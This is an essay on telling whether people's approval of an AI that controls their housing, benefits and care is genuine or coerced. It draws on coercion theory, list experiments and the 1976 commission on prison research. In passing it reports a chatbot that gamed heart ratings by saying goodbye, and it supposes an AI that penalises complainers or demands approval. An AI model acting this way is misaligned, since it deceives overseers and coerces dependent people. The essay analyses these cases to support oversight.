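# Judging whether people's approval of an AI that controls them is genuine or coerced

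## The question and what approval can show

People who depend on an AI system may approve of how it treats them, and others may use that approval to train the system or to defend its power. An approval signal is any recorded sign that a person likes or accepts an AI's conduct, such as a thumbs-up, a survey answer, a petition or continued use. Fear and need can produce the same signals as good treatment. A dependent person, meaning someone who would lose something important, practical or emotional, if the AI withdrew its help, has reasons to approve that are unrelated to the AI's merits. The overseer, the person or body responsible for judging whether an AI's conduct and power are acceptable, sees the approval but not the reasons for it.

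Suppose a single AI system allocates public housing, benefits and clinic appointments in one district. The council surveys residents, and 92% approve of how the system treats them. Councillors want to renew the system's mandate based on that figure, and the supplier wants to train the next version on the survey answers.

The district is fictional, but public bodies already use AI to help allocate healthcare, housing and welfare, among other things, as Lazar (2024) notes in *Automatic Authorities*. He counts this as power over people, and measures such power partly by its scope, the share of a person's life that it reaches. The district is unusual in the scope of this power. A tenant who quarrels with an ordinary housing office can still see a doctor, but in the district the same system handles both housing and healthcare, so a tenant may reasonably wonder whether a complaint about one will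 affect the other.

### What people say about AI that decides

A figure of 92% would be far higher than the support people express for such a system when none governs them. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries for the ninth round of its Global Dialogues. It found that 36.6% agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Yet only 3.7% preferred to have an AI make community decisions for them, while 49.7% preferred an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Some 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than humans. The sample came from an online recruitment platform and two-thirds of respondents were under 35, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But sampling alone probably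 doesn't explain why so many more people think AI could decide better than want it to decide.

People view AI more favourably when its tasks are narrower. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 40% of respondents thought that using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes would be good for users, while 25% thought it would be bad.

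Continued use of an AI is poor evidence that people approve of its control over them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of 5,154 US adults surveyed in the summer of 2026 had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as loans, parole or priority for a medical procedure. Nearly a third of employed respondents said their job requires them to use AI, so their use may reflect their employers' instructions rather than approval.

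The district's 92% therefore has at least two explanations. Residents may have tried the system and changed their minds, as people often do with new services. Or living under it may have changed what they are willing to say.

### How ratings become a training target

Approval also shapes what an AI does next. Human feedback training means adjusting an AI so that it produces more of what people rate highly, and according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers still depend heavily on it. The usual procedure begins with people comparing two responses to the same request and marking the better one. Engineers then train a preference model (many papers call it a reward model), which predicts the choices people would make. A common version gives each response a score and sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B at

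1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that about 73% of people will choose it. In the last step, the AI writes many responses, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. People don't judge these responses themselves, so the AI is learning from a prediction of their approval.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using its users' reactions. Users could attach a heart to a message, and did so about once in a thousand messages. The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict which messages would earn a heart, then trained the chatbot on that prediction together with scores for helpfulness and safety. With the heaviest weight on hearts, the rate of hearts in a live test rose by 28%,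 while the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn. This happened because users tend to leave a heart when they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had earned hearts at twice the average rate in the data.

This procedure does not record why someone pressed the heart. If residents of the district gave hearts because they feared losing their tenancies, the preference model would learn to predict hearts given out of fear, and training would favour whatever conduct attracts them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues more generally that a system trained to maximise raters' approval is aligned with that procedure and not necessarily with justice.

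Approval is no longer the only training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training in which a program checks the result, for example whether a mathematical answer is right. But no program can check whether an AI treated a benefit claimant decently, so human ratings are likely to keep much of their influence in such matters.

### Four things a yes can mean

Assent is saying yes or expressing approval, for whatever reason. People in several different states of mind can assent, and a survey records the same answer for all of them.

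Satisfaction is pleasure at how things turned out. A resident who gets a flat with a garden in three weeks and gives the system five stars is satisfied. She may never have thought about how the system ranks applicants.

Acquiescence is going along without objecting. For example, a tenant thinks the ranking is wrong but sees no point in saying so, and ticks "approve" to finish the form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes a widely held view that acquiescence is enough to make an authority effective but cannot give it a right to rule.

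Consent is an act that gives permission. A patient reads what the system does, learns that she could use a staffed desk instead, and signs a form allowing it to book her appointments until December. She may dislike the system and still have consented. Silence can also count as consent under certain conditions. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of that philosopher's account, gives some of the conditions: people must know how to dissent, dissenting must be reasonably easy, and its consequences must not be extremely harmful. Simmons imagines a board meeting at which anyone who wants to object must first cut off an arm, so silence there would not show consent.

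Endorsement is a person's own favourable judgement of the AI's conduct or control, made with adequate information and freedom to judge otherwise. For example, a retired housing officer whom the system has turned down reads the allocation rules, compares his case with his neighbours', and concludes that it was right to put a family ahead of him. He endorses the decision even though he is dissatisfied with the outcome. His endorsement is more useful to an overseer than a five-star rating.

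Endorsement can also be more or less durable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) offers a formal measure, J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T), where τ is the whole course of a person's dealings with an AI, θ_T is their preferences at the end, and D is the degree to which those final preferences support what happened. This would detect approval that the user later regretted. It is less useful when the AI shaped the final preferences, because the AI has then partly shaped the standard used to judge it. Reflective endorsement is a more demanding standard, which requires that the approval would survive learning how it was formed and considering it without pressure.

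Some people give ratings without having an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no view, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing datasets, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They propose checking whether a person gives the same answer on different days and to different wordings of the question. This is a good way to find people with no opinion, but it will not find people who approve out of fear, because a tenant who fears eviction will approve every month, however the council words the question.

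### Evidence and permission

The councillors want the 92% approval to show that the system's conduct is good and to give the system the right to hold its power. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly distinguishes alignment, which concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives, from legitimacy, which concerns what right anyone has to set and enforce them.

*Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons, 1999) argues that a state's virtues can justify its existence without giving it a right to impose duties on a particular person. Similarly, a business may be efficient, generous and good to its willing clients without gaining any right to have you as a client. Simmons thinks a state's right to impose duties on someone has to come from its actual history with that person, and above all from their free and informed consent. He also rejects the idea, common in social science, that a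 government is legitimate when its subjects believe it is. If belief were enough, a state could make itself more legitimate by indoctrinating its subjects.

People's approval of a system can therefore be good evidence that it treats them well without giving it permission to rule them. Suppose the residents answer anonymously, know the rules well and have other places to live. Their 92% approval is then strong evidence that the system allocates fairly, but they were asked how it treats them, not whether it should rule them. The Global Dialogues answers suggest that many people would treat these as separate questions.

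The reverse can also happen. Suppose that before the system starts, residents vote in a free and well-informed referendum to let it run for two years. On most consent theories this vote gives permission, but it is not evidence about the system's conduct, because the system has not done anything yet. If the system is later found to favour some neighbourhoods, the referendum result does not count against that finding.

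Simmons describes his own position as a minority one, and others tie the two uses more closely together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joseph Raz holds that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. Evidence of good conduct would then help to establish permission. The dissertation *Legitimacy and democracy* holds that a political order is legitimate to the degree that its subjects widely and voluntarily accept it because of how well it governs. On that view, approval counts directly, but only if it is voluntary. The councillors still have to ask what produced the 92%, whichever of these positions they take.

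### How much one approval is worth

Approval is informative only if good conduct makes it more likely than bad conduct does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Starting from even odds that the system's conduct is good or bad, the probability of good conduct after one approval is

P(approval if good) / [P(approval if good) + P(approval if bad)].

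Suppose that 95% of residents would approve of good conduct and 30% would approve of bad conduct. One resident's approval then raises the probability of good conduct from 50% to 0.95 / 1.25, or 76%. Now suppose that residents depend on the system so heavily that 90% would approve even of bad conduct. The same approval raises the probability only to 0.95 / 1.85, or about 51%. Well-treated residents are as likely to approve as before, but their approval is now very weak evidence of good conduct because badly treated residents are almost as likely to give it.

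Dependence weakens disapproval as evidence less than it weakens approval. In the dependent district, one resident's disapproval lowers the probability of good conduct from 50% to 33%, much more than one approval raises it.

Weak evidence adds up in a large survey, but which conclusion it supports depends on how many residents would say they approve even if the councillors behaved badly. If 95% would say so under good conduct and 90% under bad conduct, a result of 92% among a thousand residents answering independently would favour the hypothesis of bad conduct by about 300 to 1, because 92 is closer to 90 than to 95. If only 80% would say so under bad conduct, the same result would point overwhelmingly to good conduct. The survey does not measure the rate under bad conduct, and no overseer is likely to know it to within a few points. The answers are also not really independent, since one rumour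 that complainers wait longer for repairs could change hundreds of them together.

People may approve of an AI's bad conduct more often than its good conduct, in which case their approval counts against the system. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found above-average thumbs-up rates in conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions.

### Why different pressures need different tests

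Coercion, undue influence and dependence can all increase the number of people who approve of bad conduct. They do so in different ways, and a test that detects one can miss another. Lazar's account of power helps explain why. One person can control another by changing his options or by changing what he believes and wants. Alice changes Bob's options when she threatens to have his arm broken unless he hands over company secrets.

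Coercion means obtaining assent by threatening to make a person worse off than they would or should otherwise be. A coerced resident usually still knows that the treatment is bad but hides that opinion, so the natural test is to make it safe to answer honestly and see whether approval falls. An anonymous survey run by a body with no link to the system might be enough, if residents believe it is anonymous.

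Anonymity does little against undue influence, which in law is the misuse of a relationship of trust or dependence to obtain a decision that the person did not make freely. If a resident has taken the system's advice for years and it has steered her into supporting its renewal, she will say yes as readily in a secret ballot as in public, because she means it. An overseer has to examine the relationship instead, by asking what the system told her, what it left out, and whether anyone else advised her.

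A resident who depends entirely on the system for housing and medical care may avoid any answer that could disturb the arrangement, or stop asking himself whether he likes it, even if the system behaves impeccably. An investigator looking for threats or manipulation would find none. It would help to learn how he answers once he has another way to get housing and care, but somebody would have to provide one.

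## Coerced approval and concealed dissent

A survey should expose coerced approval if people can safely give honest answers. But to judge whether approval is coerced, an overseer also has to know what counts as a threat, which philosophers dispute.

### What makes a proposal coercive

Most modern work on coercion starts from an essay that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. P coerces Q into not doing A if and only if:

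- P aims to keep Q from doing A;
- P communicates a claim to Q;
- according to the claim, P will respond to A in a way that makes it less attractive to Q than not doing it;
- Q finds the claim credible;
- Q does not do A; and
- part of Q's reason is to make P's response less likely.

Suppose a message tells tenants that giving the district's system a bad rating will move them down the repairs list. A tenant who believes the message and gives five stars because of it is coerced. Her neighbour read the same message but gives five stars because her own repairs were quick, so she is not coerced. One threat can therefore produce both coerced and sincere approval.

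The political theorist Alan Wertheimer argued that coercion depends on what the proposer owes the other person. Millum and Garnett, in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, quote a formulation he wrote with Franklin Miller. On this view, coercion invalidates consent only if the proposer threatens to violate the person's rights or to fail in an obligation to her, and she has no reasonable alternative. A gunman who demands a wallet meets both conditions. A patient with appendicitis whose surgeon tells him he will probably die without an operation also has no reasonable alternative, but the surgeon is not threatening to wrong him, so his consent is valid.

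### The baseline problem

A threat is something that would make a person worse off than they would be in some other situation, which philosophers call the baseline. Suppose an AI that manages a woman's prescriptions and benefit claims tells her, "I will stop helping you unless you approve of me." This is a threat if the baseline is the help she now expects, because she would be worse off without it. If the baseline is her life before she had the AI, she would only be back where she started, so the statement looks like an offer of further help in exchange for her approval.

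Nozick saw that what people expect can be a bad baseline. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning promises not to beat him tomorrow if the slave does A. Kiener, in *Coercion*, explains that this is an offer compared with what normally happens (a statistical baseline) but a threat compared with what morality requires (a moral baseline). In a milder version that could arise in the district, the system ignores a block's broken heating for years, then promises repairs to tenants who sign a petition in its favour. The tenants can expect to gain by signing, but it would be perverse if years of neglect turned a threat into an offer, so the moral baseline seems right here.

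The moral baseline works less well when nobody owes the help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes a difficulty about rescue: if refusing to save a drowning person violates no right, then demanding an exorbitant payment for an easy rescue would not count as coercion. An AI that is the only source of vital help is in a position similar to the rescuer's.

When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten. In another case, an addict's regular dealer will now sell to him only if he beats someone up. The addict prefers the usual supply, so Nozick counts the dealer's proposal as a threat, even though the addict has no right to the drug. By this rule, withdrawing help from a dependent person would usually be a threat too. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, objects that the dealer has only changed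 the terms of his offer, as a shop does when it raises the price of bread.

David Zimmerman also asks how the person came to need the help. He imagines an employer who offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island while preventing anyone from building a boat. Zimmerman compares the offer with what the worker would face without the employer's interference. In the district, the council may have closed the housing office and the clinic's reception desk when it installed the AI. The comparison would then be with life with those offices still open, and a resident who lost the AI's help now would be far worse off than they would have been with the offices.

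The right baseline depends on why the councillors are asking. If they want to treat residents' approval as permission for the system to rule, they need a moral baseline, because they need to know whether anyone wronged the residents to get that approval. If they want evidence that the system behaves well, they don't have to settle which baseline is right. Approval given in return for a free bus pass may be as uninformative as approval given under threat, because both the pass and the threat give residents a reason to approve even if the system treats them badly.

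### Three cases

Suppose the AI gives later clinic appointments to patients who rate it badly. Patients have a right to their place in the queue however they rate the AI, so the penalty is wrongful. Whether they have a reasonable alternative depends on the length of the delay, whether there is another clinic, and what giving in would require of them. Wertheimer asks whether the victim is morally entitled to give in. In Kiener's examples, a threat to trample someone's flowers does not entitle them to kill, but a threat to cut off their arm may entitle them to damage a car. A false five-star rating is a small wrong, so even a moderate delay may be enough for coercion.

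If the AI keeps this rule secret, it treats patients unjustly but does not coerce them, because they can't act to avoid a penalty they don't know about. An overseer who discovers the rule should find out when patients learned of it, because ratings from before that date may still be honest.

People can also fear an AI that has made no threats. Wertheimer (2014), in *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Recruitment*, uses the term "perceived coercion" for a patient who joins his own doctor's study because he mistakenly fears he would lose his care if he refused. Nobody has communicated a threat, so the case does not meet Nozick's conditions. Scott Anderson's account comes closer to covering it, since he holds that a coercer can draw on an existing difference in power, such as that between a police officer and a citizen. A system that can end a tenancy might coerce by relying on that power without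 sending any message. If it does not rely on that power, the tenant is mistaken, but her approval is still worthless as evidence. Since there is no threat to withdraw, the council would instead have to convince residents that their ratings cannot affect their treatment.

A second handout from the same course, also called *Coercion* (2026), explains Harry Frankfurt's view that a merchant who raises his prices is usually just making a poorer offer. The offer becomes a threat if the customer cannot readily get the thing elsewhere, would be significantly worse off without it, and faces an unfair or improper price. If a provider raised the price of an AI service that its customers could not replace, a small rise to cover costs would not be a threat, but a tenfold rise for people who rely on the service to manage an illness might be.

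Millum and Garnett would treat whether these customers' consent is valid as a separate question from whether they are free. They argue that someone who accepts dangerous work because he would otherwise starve can give valid consent and still be subject to another person's will. Customers may well keep paying the provider while rating its service badly. Someone could mistake their continued use for approval, and the same mistake is easy to make with companion apps that discourage users from leaving.

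### Whether coercion needs an intention

Nozick's coercer aims to change what the other person does, which helps separate threats from warnings. Suppose the supplier announces that it will leave the district if approval falls below 80%. This is a threat if the supplier would happily stay at 70% and has committed itself to leaving only to put pressure on residents. It is a warning if the supplier could not afford to stay and says so only to let residents plan. But the supplier might be unable to stay and still make the announcement in the hope of better ratings. The handout on Nozick describes a similar case as disputed, in which an employer who really would rather close than accept a union says so to influence the vote.

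An AI could penalize complaints without any intention to do so. Training could lead it to serve complainers more slowly because their cases take longer and lower its average score, even if no engineer chose this. According to Kiener, almost all theorists think coercion requires a person or group to exert it. On that view, the slow service is an unfortunate circumstance rather than coercion, at least until the council learns of it and leaves it in place to keep ratings high.

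Frankfurt imagines one man who takes the right-hand path because somebody threatens to start an avalanche on the left, and another who takes it because he can see that a natural avalanche is coming. Frankfurt thinks neither acts more freely than the other, which seems correct for the purpose of reading ratings. Intention matters when an overseer is deciding whom to blame, but residents who fear slow service will hide their complaints whether or not anyone meant to frighten them.

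### Why privacy can expose coerced approval

A threat penalizes behavior the coercer can observe, so it can control what a tenant writes on a signed form but has much less effect on her opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes John Stuart Mill's view that social intolerance "roots out no opinions, but induces men to disguise them". Political scientists call this disguise preference falsification, a term from the economist Timur Kuran. Concealed dissent is the form of it in which people hide disapproval because they think expressing it would harm them.

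An anonymous survey can reveal concealed dissent only if residents trust whoever collects the forms. A list experiment requires less trust, because in most cases a person's answer does not reveal her opinion even to someone who knows she gave it. It has four steps:

1. A researcher divides residents at random into two groups.
2. People in the control group read three neutral statements, such as "I enjoy cooking", and say how many they agree with, but not which.
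3. People in the treatment group read the same statements plus "I approve of the system", and also give only a number.
4. The researcher subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's average.

Suppose the control group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the treatment group with 2.1. Because assignment was random, both groups should agree with the neutral statements about equally often, so the extra 0.7 comes from the added statement. Each person who approves adds one to their count, so about 70% approve. If 90% say they approve when asked directly, the difference suggests that about 20% are concealing their dissent.

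This secrecy makes the estimate much less precise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of about one statement, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, compared with about 2 points if 1,000 people answered the direct question. The secrecy is also incomplete, because a resident in the treatment group who answers "none" reveals that she does not approve. A frightened resident may therefore say "one" instead. Researchers try to choose neutral statements so that few people will accept all of them or none of them.

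### List experiments on Putin

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, used this method in early 2015 and estimated Vladimir Putin's support at about 80%, within ten points of the direct answers. In the January survey, the neutral items were three other Russian politicians. The control group supported 1.11 of them on average, and the group whose list also included Putin supported 1.92 of the four. The difference puts Putin's support at 81%. When people were asked directly, the figure was 86%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

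The same team reports later rounds in Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*. In 2020 and 2021 the list estimates were 9 to 23 points below the direct ones. Repression had increased, so the gap could have meant that more people were hiding their opposition. The researchers also ran placebo lists, which replaced Putin with people Russians had no obvious reason to be afraid of judging: the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a Communist presidential candidate. They also ran a list with the opposition leader Alexei Navalny shortly after his arrest.

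| Person and survey | Direct answer | List estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| Putin, June 2021 (two lists) | 69% | 46% and 48% | 23 and 21 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Putin, June 2022, list of leaders | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022, list of leaders | 54% | 40% | 14 |
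| Putin, June 2022, list of statements | 84% | 55% | 29 |
| Castro, June 2022, list of statements | 54% | 23% | 31 |

Frye and colleagues think the Putin gaps are more likely to come from artificial deflation, in which people undercount when a list gets longer, than from fear. If fear explained the gaps, Russians would have to be almost as afraid to admit disliking Castro and Brezhnev, but not afraid to admit liking Navalny. Careless answers cannot fully explain the gaps either, because they pull estimates towards 50%, and the 2021 estimates for Castro and Brezhnev fell well below that. Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some concealment. Direct polls still put his approval at 85–87% in 2024, according to the Russian outlet IStories (2024).

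The district's researchers would therefore need a placebo question. They could ask about the library's opening hours, both directly and by list, if another body runs the library and about as many people approve of the hours as of the system. If the gap between direct and list answers were 12 points for the library, concealment could explain only 8 points of the system's 20-point gap, and the margins of error are wide enough that the true difference could be zero. Comparing groups may be more useful. If tenants and homeowners undercount equally, a larger gap among tenants would suggest that dependence makes people hide more.

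### List experiments on the Chinese Communist Party

*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, by Carter, Carter and Schick, reports on two online surveys from June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people. In June, 94% said directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, while the list experiments put his support between 65% and 70%. When asked directly, between 85% and 89% agreed that China's system of government is better than any other they could think of, but the list experiments put agreement at just over 50%. The article gives the average overstatement as 28.5 points in one place and 25.5 in another. Both are about double the 14 points that an earlier review of 21 studies found for authoritarian governments.

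When they also asked directly about protest, only 8% of people who said they would not protest against the government gave fear as the reason. In the list version, nearly 40% of respondents agreed that they would not protest because they feared the consequences.

Carter and colleagues believe true support may be lower still, because some respondents may fear online surveillance even when they give only a number. They point out that the estimates fell further on questions that mentioned the leadership less directly. This is weak evidence, since the direct answers fell in the same order, and people may like Xi more than the system of government.

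The gaps may also be overestimated. The article reports no placebo list, and undercounting on the scale found in Russia could explain much of the difference. But simply subtracting the Russian figure from the Chinese one would not be a reliable correction, because the Russian interviews were face to face and a separate online experiment on Putin found bias in the opposite direction.

Other Chinese studies disagree about how much people conceal. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* found 16 to 22 points of concealment across four list experiments. Nicholson and Huang, in *Making the List*, found that people overstated their trust in the central government but that a majority did trust it. A study by Wenfang Tang found no concealment. Carter and colleagues object that Tang's neutral statements, such as attending a sports match every week, were too easy to check, and that people in face-to-face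 surveys sometimes count the items on their fingers.

### When the AI handles the survey

Checkable statements are a much greater problem when an AI runs the survey, because it may already hold records on everyone who answers. Suppose the neutral statements are "I visited the clinic this year", "I have a garden" and "I have lived here for five years", and the district system's records show that two are true of a particular tenant. If she gets the longer list, which adds a statement of approval for the AI, and answers "two", the system can infer that she does not approve. Statements about tastes would be safer, but a system with years of her messages might predict those too.

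Secrecy can fail even if the system never makes such a calculation, because a tenant who suspects that it could will add one to her count to be safe. If enough tenants do this, the list estimate rises to match the direct answer, and the councillors may take the lack of a gap as proof that nobody is afraid. An outside body should therefore write the lists, assign the groups and keep the individual answers, passing only totals to the council and the supplier. Tenants would probably trust paper forms more than the app they use to request repairs.

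### Approval that secrecy leaves unchanged

Even a secret survey can reveal only the dissent that people know they have. If most residents have nowhere else to go and have therefore persuaded themselves that the system treats them well, a direct question and a list experiment may both show 90% approval, and so no concealed dissent.

Measuring faster, less deliberate reactions may not help. Implicit association tests time how fast people link a word such as "government" with good or bad words. Carter and colleagues warn that a fast positive response may reflect an internalised threat of repression rather than support for the government. Some prisoners who took part in research denied that anyone had coerced them. If they meant it, they would have given the same answer in a list experiment.

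## What research on prisoners showed about sincere consent

In the mid-1970s, the US Congress asked the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research to investigate, among other things, how free prisoners were to accept or refuse to take part in medical research. The Commission's *Report and Recommendations* (1976) records that nearly all the prisoners who took part considered their participation voluntary and wanted the research to continue. The Commission did not accuse them of lying, but it concluded that prisons lacked the conditions for a sufficiently voluntary choice.

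### What prisoners told the Commission

Drug companies used prisoners mainly for phase 1 tests, which give a new drug to healthy people for the first time to find out how it acts and what dose is safe. In 1975, 14 companies ran these tests on nearly 3,600 prisoners. One of the largest programmes was at the State Prison of Southern Michigan at Jackson, where two companies had built research facilities on the prison grounds. About 800 of Jackson's 5,200 prisoners were in the pool of potential subjects.

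Members of the Commission visited Jackson in November 1975 and talked with 80 prisoners. Staff had drawn names from the prison's master list, and the sample included both research participants and non-participants, all of whom had accepted an invitation. The prisoners unanimously said that research in prisons should not stop. They generally denied that anyone had coerced them, and they knew that the parole board would not learn whether they had taken part. Their main motive was money. Their strongest complaint was that the prison limited research pay to what its other jobs paid, and they also said that officials arbitrarily barred some men from joining.

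These complaints are a reason to believe the prisoners. Frightened men would probably not have criticised prison officials to a government commission, and the Jackson prisoners criticised the prison more than the research. But prisoners who ignored the invitation gave no opinion. The research participants also differed from other prisoners. Black prisoners made up almost 68% of the non-participants but only about 31% of the subject pool, and a strikingly large share of the pool lived in the prison's two honor blocks. Research may have been a privilege that better-placed prisoners managed to get and wanted to keep.

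Prisoners' views were less uniform in a separate survey. Early in 1976 the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed 181 recent research subjects in four prisons. Nearly all of them said that taking part was voluntary and that the information they had received was understandable and correct. About a third had expected some risk, and about 90% were willing to take part again. The Center also interviewed 45 prisoners in two of the prisons who had never taken part or had not done so recently. They viewed the research less favourably on average. Some strongly opposed it, and some suggested abolishing it. Several feared serious harm or mistrusted the researchers, while others said only that nobody had asked them to take part.

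A survey of participants alone would have missed nearly all of this opposition. The district's council could make the same mistake if it surveyed only people who currently receive housing or benefits through the system, because it would miss anyone who gave up on applying.

### Why the Commission was not persuaded

The Commission worked from two principles. Respect for persons requires promoting and protecting people's autonomy, and justice requires treating individuals and groups fairly. It admitted that both principles could support letting prisoners volunteer. If respect means allowing people to live by their own deliberate choices, a ban fails to respect prisoners, and it also deprives them arbitrarily of a benefit that other people can have. The Commission preferred a different reading, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

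1. Respecting people includes protecting their autonomy as well as deferring to their choices.
2. If people regularly do things that they would avoid if they were stronger or better off, respect requires protecting them from whatever appears to compel them.
3. Prisoners live in social and economic deprivation, which lets researchers bring them studies that better-placed people would ordinarily refuse.
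4. This deprivation compromises prisoners' freedom, even though they say that they take part freely.
5. Prisons are closed institutions, so officials have opportunities to abuse their authority.
6. Research that is not meant to benefit the prisoners themselves should therefore go ahead only where safeguards reduce these pressures.

This argument holds even if prisoners are sincere and competent. If a drug trial is the only way for a man to earn money for soap, he may understand the trial perfectly and want very much to join it. But he would probably want to join a badly run trial too, so his consent is weak evidence that this one is well run. The Commission therefore judged the conditions in which prisoners consented, and asking them more about their sincerity would not have changed its conclusion.

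Some evidence casts doubt on the claim that people in better circumstances would refuse such studies. John Arnold, a researcher who had tested drugs in prisons for much of his 29-year career, opened a centre in Kansas City for volunteers who were not in prison. About 60% of his last 150 subjects were former prisoners, and 5 to 10% had taken part in his earlier prison studies. So at least a few men volunteered again once they were free. But 90% of the 150 were recently or seasonally unemployed, so most probably still needed the money badly. Arnold's figures also can't show how many former prisoners stayed away.

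The argument applied even to low-risk research. According to insurance figures for Arnold's centre, volunteers faced only slightly more risk than office secretaries did at work, and one-ninth the risk that miners did. The Commission accepted that the risks might be rather small, but it objected to researchers placing even small burdens on people because they were captive and conveniently available. A similar objection would apply if the district's supplier tried out its untested versions there because the residents had nowhere else to go. Even sincere consent from the residents would not make that distribution of burdens fair.

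The Commission also found little evidence that researchers needed to use prisoners. If the need had been strong, the Commission might have tolerated more pressure on prisoners.

### The conditions it required

Some commissioners opposed all research unrelated to prisoners' own health, but they agreed to permit it under strict conditions. The research had to meet an important need, and there had to be compelling reasons to use prisoners and a fair way of involving them. The Commission then set out what a prison would have to provide before anyone could treat its prisoners' consent as voluntary:

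- Prisoners could communicate with outsiders without censorship, and confidentially with lawyers, inspectors and the committees responsible for their complaints and for reviewing the research.
- A grievance committee of elected prisoners, prisoner advocates and local people could obtain effective redress.
- The prison met 17 standards of living, covering such things as overcrowding, working toilets, medical care and private visits.
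- Prisoners who wanted other work could find it at pay comparable to that for research.
- Parole boards could not take participation into account, and prisoners knew this for certain.

An accrediting office would inspect the prison. Anyone who wanted to do the research would have to prove that it met all the requirements, and existing projects without certification would have to end within a year.

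Deciding how much to pay prisoners was difficult. High pay might tempt them to accept risks they would otherwise refuse, but low pay would let drug companies profit from their captivity. One suggestion was for companies to pay the full rate paid outside prison, with each subject receiving the ordinary prison wage and the rest going to a fund that prisoners would help manage. The council could avoid part of this problem by paying residents for the time they spend reviewing the system, at the same rate whether they praise or criticize it.

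### Walla Walla and Marquette

Members of the Commission also visited two programmes for prisoners whom staff at ordinary prisons found hard to manage. Neither was a research project, but both controlled much of the prisoners' daily lives, so what those prisoners said is more comparable to approval of the district's AI than anything the research subjects said.

In a programme at the Washington State Penitentiary in Walla Walla, each new arrival started in an isolation cell. His only visitors were the director and other prisoners in the programme, who explained its rules and urged him to conform. When he was willing, he moved to an open ward run almost entirely by the prisoners. The group enforced rules against fighting, swearing and prison jargon by sending offenders back to isolation, and it decided when they could return. Most men stayed for a long time. Going back to ordinary prison would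 have been dangerous, because men in the programme gained reputations as informers. In interviews they had only praise for the programme. They admitted they had resented the isolation, but claimed that nothing else had ever made them think seriously about their behaviour.

At the Michigan Intensive Program Center in Marquette, prisoners earned tokens for correct behaviour, such as making the bed, and used them to rise through six levels of comfort and privilege. The programme was meant to make them manageable enough to return to ordinary prison. They tolerated it grudgingly, called it "just another lock-up" and were determined not to let it change them. They objected mainly that officials could send a man there arbitrarily.

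It is tempting to conclude that dependence produced the praise at Walla Walla. But there are several other explanations, and more than one may be true:

- The Walla Walla programme may have been better. Men who had left prison reportedly did very well, though apparently nobody kept follow-up records.
- The men may have hidden their criticisms because the group could send them back to isolation.
- They may have come to believe in the programme because leaving it was dangerous.
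- A man had to conform before he could join the ward, so it may have held few people who were likely to object.
- Running the unit may have given the men a pride in it that prisoners at Marquette had no reason to feel.
- The men at Marquette may have understated their approval. They expected to return to ordinary prison, where, according to a sociologist who advised the Commission, the inmates' code rejected cooperation with the authorities.

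Interviews with former members who had moved somewhere safe would have helped, since praise that came from fear or need should fade once the danger has gone. Interviews with men still in the isolation cells would have helped too. The Commission reports neither, and the two programmes differed in too many ways for a comparison to establish the cause.

Similarly, a tenant in the district might have told the AI which of her neighbours sublet their flats illegally. If the council replaced the AI and opened its records, the neighbours might find out that she reported them. She might therefore strongly and sincerely support renewing the AI, and an investigator who asked whether it had ever threatened her would not learn why.

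### Later interviews with prisoners

Defenders of prison research point out that prisoners in modern studies rarely describe pressure to join. Paul Christopher, a psychiatrist at Brown University, and his colleagues interviewed 55 prisoners who had enrolled in clinical trials on subjects such as addiction and depression. *Using Prisoners as Research Subjects Raises Ethical Concerns* (Evans, 2017) reports that none of them described coercion, and 43 said specifically that they had not been coerced. Many described pressure not to enrol. Seventeen said that a relative, a friend or another prisoner had discouraged them from taking part, and 16 had overheard prison officers criticising the study. Six worried that some medical staff would treat them worse for enrolling.

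Overseers of an AI should look for this kind of pressure too. If housing officers who fear for their jobs show that they dislike the system, tenants who need those officers' goodwill may rate it lower than they think it deserves.

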